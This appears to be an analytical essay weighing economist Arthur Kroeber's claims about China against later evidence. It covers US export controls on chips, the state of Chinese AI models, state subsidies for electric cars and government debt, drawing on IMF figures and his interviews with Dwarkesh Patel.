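Supporters of the rule could accept Kroeber's figures and draw the opposite conclusion, since thousands of companies getting around the list through their ownership structure would mean the loophole was very large. *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory*, a commentary in the Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, called the old exemption for affiliates a bureaucratic absurdity left over from a time when controls were mostly about nuclear weapons and missiles.

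Kroeber was right that the change was more than technical. China answered on 9 October with export rules that applied outside its borders. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reported that Cui Fan, a trade specialist in Beijing, considered this a moderate response, although many in Washington thought it disproportionate. On 1 November the Trump administration said it would suspend the 50 per cent rule as part of a trade deal with China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*, a legal commentary. Within five weeks, China had persuaded Washington to suspend a major control. This fits Kroeber's view that pressure on China has limits, but it gives little indication of whether the rule would have worked if Washington had kept it.

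### Chinese AI falls behind

Defenders of export controls often have a narrower goal than the one Wang and Kroeber criticise. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argues that the United States should deny China the technology for advanced AI because Beijing wants to use AI in its armed forces. Controls could achieve that even if China went on to dominate electric cars, batteries and solar panels. The paper also disputes the "Sputnik moment" argument, pointing out that Xi's drive for self-reliance began before the chip controls and so can't be a response to them.

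The essay's chronology supports FDD here, since it begins with Made in China 2025 and presents the first controls as Washington's reaction to that plan. Kroeber still has a reasonable answer. Beijing had long wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies preferred better foreign ones until they could no longer count on getting them. The controls may have changed firms' behaviour more than the government's aims.

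Supporters of controls gained ground in November 2026. On 5 November Kroeber wrote for Gavekal that the Democrats' landslide in the midterm elections would not change China policy in the short run, and that the "uneasy stalemate" between the two countries should last at least until the Communist Party's congress in autumn 2027. A week later he and Khawaja wrote about a scandal at Nvidia, warning that the company might be found to have colluded in smuggling AI chips to China through Singapore, and that Congress might tighten the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job and got it back before the end of the month. By then the United States had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. It also began to require foundries such as TSMC and Samsung to obtain a licence before making advanced logic chips for Chinese companies. The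 stalemate may survive, but it already looks less stable than it did in Kroeber's note.

On 30 November Kroeber and Khawaja published a briefing called "Three Questions On The State Of China AI". According to Gavekal's public summary, the mood in the industry had darkened over several months as Chinese developers realised that they were "falling farther behind the American frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. Kroeber and Khawaja asked how much tighter American controls would get, how bad things would become for Chinese AI companies, and how much robots and self-driving cars, where China's manufacturing strength gives it an edge, could make up for it.

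The briefing contradicts the essay on AI models. In August 2025 Wang and Kroeber wrote that Chinese language models were at most six months behind and that the gap was "steadily shrinking". Fifteen months later Kroeber said it was widening. Both statements may have been accurate at the time, but the essay used the shrinking gap as evidence that the controls were not holding China back, and that evidence no longer holds. Cheap electricity, which the essay presented as a crucial advantage in AI, has not been enough for Chinese developers to keep up.

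Export controls are only part of the explanation. An unsigned Gavekal brief lists two other problems alongside the new limits on remote computing. American labs are cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, and Chinese companies struggle to earn money from their models. Another unsigned brief concluded that China would probably not race ahead even if the American AI boom collapsed. If that is right, Chinese AI has weaknesses that would remain even if Washington lifted every control.

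The two texts are compatible on technology as a whole. The 2025 essay was mostly about manufacturing and energy, and it said the United States was still ahead in AI, software and biotechnology. The 2026 briefing still gives China an edge in robots and autonomous driving because it is so good at manufacturing. Even the new foundry rule may not affect much of Chinese industry. Khawaja wrote for Gavekal on 3 December that American officials would probably aim it at AI chips and let most other projects through. Kroeber's claim that sanctions won't derail Chinese industry has held up well so far, but he was wrong to extend it to AI models.

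## What he says in interviews, and where others disagree

Kroeber spent much of 2016 promoting *China's Economy*. The book's website lists six interviews from May to August, and one for the Cheung Kong business school came out in November. They are useful to compare with his 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel because the interviewers asked about many of the same topics, especially debt, the role of the state and whether China would end up like Japan.

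### What he expected in 2016

Kroeber thought then that China's easy growth was over. He told Nunlist that a poor country gets richer by accumulating factories, roads and power stations, and that at first almost anything it builds brings a good return. Later each new mile of road brings a smaller return, and growth has to come from using the existing capital better. He thought returns in China had been falling since 2008. In his view, state firms were useful while the country was building, but private firms use capital more efficiently, so China now needed "less state and more market". In Global Finance's *China Battles Aging And Debt*, an undated interview, he put the return on assets at about 3 per cent for state firms and 9 per cent for private ones.

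He doubted that Xi Jinping would go that way. In *What Everyone Needs to Know About China's Economy*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he argued that the leadership wanted markets to be "decisive" and state firms to stay "dominant", and had not resolved the contradiction. In *Making Sense Of The Economic Policy Mess*, a 2016 editorial for his journal, he wrote that until June 2015 one could still maintain "with a straight face" that Xi was attempting market reform. Since then the government had propped up the stock market, mishandled a change in the currency regime and abandoned its boldest plans for state firms. In November he told Nunlist that the signals from Beijing were mixed, but that the leadership's strong desire to keep a very large state role was "a real obstacle" to a more efficient economy.

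In August he told *The Diplomat* that China's total debt had reached 250 per cent of GDP, up from 150 per cent seven years earlier. He did not expect a crisis, because crises start when borrowers can't get funding, and bank deposits covered almost all of China's debt. In the United States before the 2008 crash, deposits had covered less than 30 cents of each dollar of debt. He worried that banks would keep lending to unproductive firms until China in the 2020s resembled Japan in the 1990s, with "high debt, low growth, entrenched deflation". If Beijing reformed, he thought growth of 5 per cent a year without a huge rise in credit was about the best it could hope for.

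China has seen parts of both outcomes. The International Monetary Fund's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its regular review of the economy, puts average growth at 4.9 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, almost exactly the rate in his good case. But it also reports that total debt reached 313 per cent of GDP in 2025, that consumer prices did not rise that year, and that the GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, fell for the third year running. Kroeber was right about debt and deflation but too pessimistic about how fast China could grow despite them. The IMF expects growth to slow to 3.4 per cent by 2030, so the slowdown he feared may come later than he expected.

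By 2025 he was defending some of the waste. He told Dwarkesh that economists trained in the United States commit an "efficiency fallacy" when they assume that China would have grown faster if it had wasted less. If banks had demanded proof of a good return on every loan, they would have lent much less, and poor regions might have got very little. This is compatible with his 2016 view, since he is talking about the building stage. But in 2016 he was much more interested in how China would leave that stage.

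He also called a Japanese-style crisis "very, very unlikely". Japanese banks and companies had owned one another's shares, whose value depended on land, so the collapse in land prices hurt both. China forbids such cross-holdings. That is a good reason to doubt a crisis, but in 2016 he feared slow stagnation without one, which a ban on cross-holdings does not prevent. Bai Chong'en, the economist whose work on saving Kroeber had used in 2010, gave the South China Morning Post a more relevant reason for optimism. Japan was already rich when its bubble burst, while China is a middle-income country with plenty of room to grow.

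### The state as a venture capital fund

Kroeber told Patel that the Chinese state works much like a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in many young companies, expects most to fail, and relies on a few big successes to cover the losses. But the state, he said, can lose money for far longer and doesn't much care about financial returns. Choosing the industries was fairly easy. The official list of "strategic emerging industries", drawn up around 2010, included obvious candidates such as semiconductors and industrial automation.

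His main example is the electric car. From the early 1990s China made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese firms, which were supposed to learn the business and eventually take over. After 25 years the Chinese partners were still living off the dividends, and the foreigners still supplied the designs and technology. So between about 2005 and 2010 Beijing decided to skip a generation of technology and back electric vehicles. Kroeber cited estimates that subsidies to the industry and its suppliers totaled $200 billion to $300 billion.

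For about ten years the results were modest. BYD, a mostly private company, got good at batteries, but few people wanted its cars. Then in 2018 the government let Tesla build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, which it had never allowed a carmaker to do before. Tesla's cars were popular. BYD and its competitors saw that they were bad at design, hired German designers, and by about 2022 could compete with Tesla on both price and quality.

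Subsidies matter less in the story than in the comparison. By Kroeber's account, they produced good batteries but unappealing cars until a foreign company showed Chinese firms what buyers wanted. But BYD could hardly have caught up in three years without the battery industry that subsidies helped build. When Patel asked how much of the spending was necessary, Kroeber compared it to advertising, where half the money works but nobody knows which half. He also insisted that subsidies would have failed without fierce competition at home and pressure to export, since a company can't rig the world market as it might a closed domestic one.

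Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, had been on the podcast shortly before and told Patel that stories of Chinese industrial success suffer from "selection bias", because people notice the winners. BYD got its early funding mainly from private investors, he said, and for every success of state finance there may be more than a dozen failures. A private fund might have a similar failure rate, but Shih thought the Chinese state wasted far more money. Kroeber agrees that the state wastes money, so the two men disagree about whether its money produced the winners. Investors in a venture fund also choose the risk, whereas the Chinese savers who pay for the state's failures get about 1 per cent on their deposits, according to Shih, and can't legally move much money abroad.

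Kroeber thought the United States should repeat China's Tesla experiment in reverse and let Chinese makers of electric cars, batteries and industrial equipment build factories there, with strict rules about data. He said Americans had legitimate fears about where factory data would end up. He expected Beijing to resist for fear that its own technology would leak.

### Weak demand and falling prices

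Kroeber sees serious drawbacks in all this. He thinks China's leaders, like the optimists of Silicon Valley, suffer from "technological fetishism", a belief that better hardware will enrich everyone. Most Chinese people work in other parts of the economy. While the government was spending heavily on hardware, it tightened its control of services. In November 2020 it stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate from selling shares to the public, and it then restricted internet companies, private lending and health care. As in his *Foreign Affairs* essay with Dan Wang, Kroeber blamed the regulation of services for scarce jobs and cautious spending. He added that China was close to a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices and weak demand make each other worse.

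He told Patel that returns on investment were falling and that more companies were earning too little to pay the interest on their debts. He said the state had spent 45 years building a system to promote investment and almost no time encouraging demand. The IMF has a similar diagnosis and wants Beijing to spend more on households and less on industry. Husna (2026) reported in *IMF Holds China 2026 Growth Outlook, Flags Property Risks* that the IMF had asked Beijing to cut industrial support from 4 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent.

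Kroeber and the IMF differ on how much growth China is losing. Kroeber said growth was "probably well below potential". The IMF estimates that output in 2025 was only about 1 per cent below what the economy could produce without overheating, and that the gap was closing. Kroeber may have used "potential" to mean what China could achieve with better policies, which is a looser idea and much harder to measure.

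### How much the government owes

Patel put Shih's debt figures to Kroeber, who said he would "respectfully disagree". Kroeber thought that central and local government together probably owed less than 100 per cent of GDP. Shih had estimated that local governments alone owed 120 to 140 per cent. Adding the central government's 60 to 70 per cent, he said the total was "pushing 200%". Shih had studied the subject closely. *Local Government Debt Dynamics in China* (Shih and Elkobi, 2023) covers both local governments' official bonds and the debts of their financing vehicles, which are companies that borrow to build roads, railways and industrial parks.

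Much of the gap comes from the financing vehicles. Their debts are formally corporate, but the government may have to repay them. Kroeber also suspected that the larger estimates count some debts twice. Suppose a city borrows 100 yuan from the public and lends it to its own construction company. Each then owes 100 yuan, but together they owe outsiders only 100. A long chain of such loans can greatly inflate the total.

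The IMF publishes three measures of government debt. The narrowest covers debt in the official budget, and the widest, which it calls augmented debt, adds government investment funds and the financing vehicles. Continuum Economics' *China* gives recent figures for the middle measure, and Trading Economics has the 2024 figure.

| Government debt, per cent of GDP | 2024 | 2026 (projected) | 2030 (projected) |
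|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 60.9 | 75.1 | 86.9 |
| General government | 88.3 | 107 | 124 |
| Augmented | 117.0 | 135.3 | 153.7 |

Kroeber's answer fits the middle row for 2024, the last full year before he spoke. But Patel had asked about the financing vehicles, and the IMF's figure with those included was well over 100 per cent, which was still much closer to Kroeber's estimate than to Shih's.

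Kroeber also offered a quick check. If all debt in China comes to about 300 per cent of GDP and the government owes 200, everyone else must owe surprisingly little. The IMF's 2025 figures put total debt at 313 per cent of GDP and household debt at 59, so if the government owes 200, only 54 is left for companies. The IMF puts corporate debt at 122 per cent, after counting the financing vehicles' debt as the government's. For Shih to be right, more than half of that corporate debt must also be the government's, or the total must be far too low. Either is possible in a country with so many state firms, but it is a lot to assume.

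Shih's argument about where the debt is heading is stronger than Kroeber's. Kroeber told Patel that stronger demand and a little inflation would probably solve the problem in ten or twenty years, as they had after the bad loans of the late 1990s. In 2025 total debt grew by 8.6 per cent, while GDP in current prices grew by less than 4 per cent. Falling prices make the debt burden heavier. Shih described a recent refinancing of local debt, worth close to 10 trillion yuan, as an accounting exercise that lowered the interest bill without reducing what was owed. He also said some teachers and civil servants go unpaid for four or five months of the year.

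### AI at the edge of his competence

Patel asked how China could fail to dominate AI by 2035. Kroeber said the question was "verging a little bit beyond my realm of competence" and that he didn't pretend to understand AI very well. He drew on the idea in Amar Bhidé's book *The Venturesome Economy* that innovation depends on customers as much as on inventors. He argued that if most of the profit from AI comes from applications, and large language models are "just the substrate", the country with the widest range of customers should do best. American companies could sell almost everywhere, he said, while China had shut itself into a "walled garden", though he gave China the advantage in electric power.

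Patel suggested that Beijing might order Huawei and ByteDance to hand all their chips to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Kroeber was confident that it would not, because the big technology companies had their own money and friends in government, and even Beijing could not force them all to work together. He conceded that spreading scarce chips among rivals would slow China down until it could make enough of its own.

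By late 2026 that concession looked more important than his point about applications. Chinese developers had fallen further behind in the models themselves, as he acknowledged in his November briefing, and a shortage of computing power was one reason. The companies were also still competing. In *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)* (2026), Lei Du describes the city governments of Shanghai, Beijing and Hangzhou as the real power brokers of Chinese AI, each anxious not to miss out. So the venture fund is several rival funds, which makes pooling even less likely.

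Foreign AI companies still find it hard to enter China, but Chinese models are clearly reaching customers abroad. In April 2026 Alice Han and James Kynge discussed how China was becoming the leading exporter of AI tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for using a model, because its models were so much cheaper than American ones (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Kroeber could reply that the foreign firms buying those tokens build the applications and may keep most of the profit.

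### Lost contacts and a classroom in New York

Patel asked how the United States and China could warn each other if an AI system did something dangerous. Kroeber had no good answer. The Cold War hotline worked because a few people controlled each side's nuclear weapons, while AI is spread among many companies and laboratories. He was alarmed at how little the two governments still talked. He said Donald Trump had inherited about 100 working-level dialogues with China in 2017 and replaced them all with trade talks. He believed that losing one channel, between the two countries' disease-control agencies, had caused many deaths at the start of the pandemic.

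Kroeber oversimplified the history a little. In April 2017, Trump and Xi set up four new high-level dialogues, on security, law enforcement, economics and culture, and these met before they lapsed. The broad decline is still real. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Zhang (2026) wrote that the question was whether they could keep rivalry from becoming a long-term technological rupture. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thought AI governance might come up before another summit, which they expected in September. Summits bring two leaders together, which is close to the hotline model that Kroeber thought unsuited to AI. The working-level contacts whose loss he regretted would involve many more people.

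He thinks personal contact matters just as much, and cites his executive MBA course at NYU as evidence. Before the pandemic, four or five of his usual 20 to 25 students had always spent some time in China, often only a couple of weeks on a study tour, and they would correct the others from experience. Then the tours stopped, and for a couple of years none of his students had been there. Those classes had a much more negative view of China, one he called "cartoonish".

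This is an anecdote from one observer, who measured nothing and was recalling a handful of small classes to support a case he already believed. Other things had also changed between the earlier and later classes, including the pandemic and the growing hostility between the two governments, which could have soured students' opinions wherever they had travelled. Testing the claim would mean questioning the same students before and after a trip, comparing them with classmates who stayed at home, and checking whether the travellers knew more about China or merely liked it better. Kroeber said he was convinced that such contact has "a gigantic impact", but what he saw in his classes isn't enough to show that.

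### Friendly hosts

Interviews show more clearly than his published work how sure Kroeber is. He and Dan Wang wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were at most six months behind. Kroeber warned Patel that he felt out of his depth on the subject, but the essay includes no such warning. Wang's expertise may account for its confidence.

Kroeber's hosts have mostly liked him. The Sinica Podcast, a weekly programme on current affairs in China, introduced his 2016 book as a "refreshing antidote" to predictions of collapse and of unstoppable growth. Patel called the same book the most useful resource he had found on how China works, and began by saying that he had never understood why a rich China would be a problem. He pressed Kroeber on debt and on why such a competent government still ruled a fairly poor country, but he never asked where the subsidy estimates came from or questioned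 the story of the 100 dialogues.

Patel also presented the opposing view on debt from memory. He said Shih put local debt at 100 to 150 per cent of GDP, a wider range than Shih had given. Shih was not there to answer the charge of double counting.
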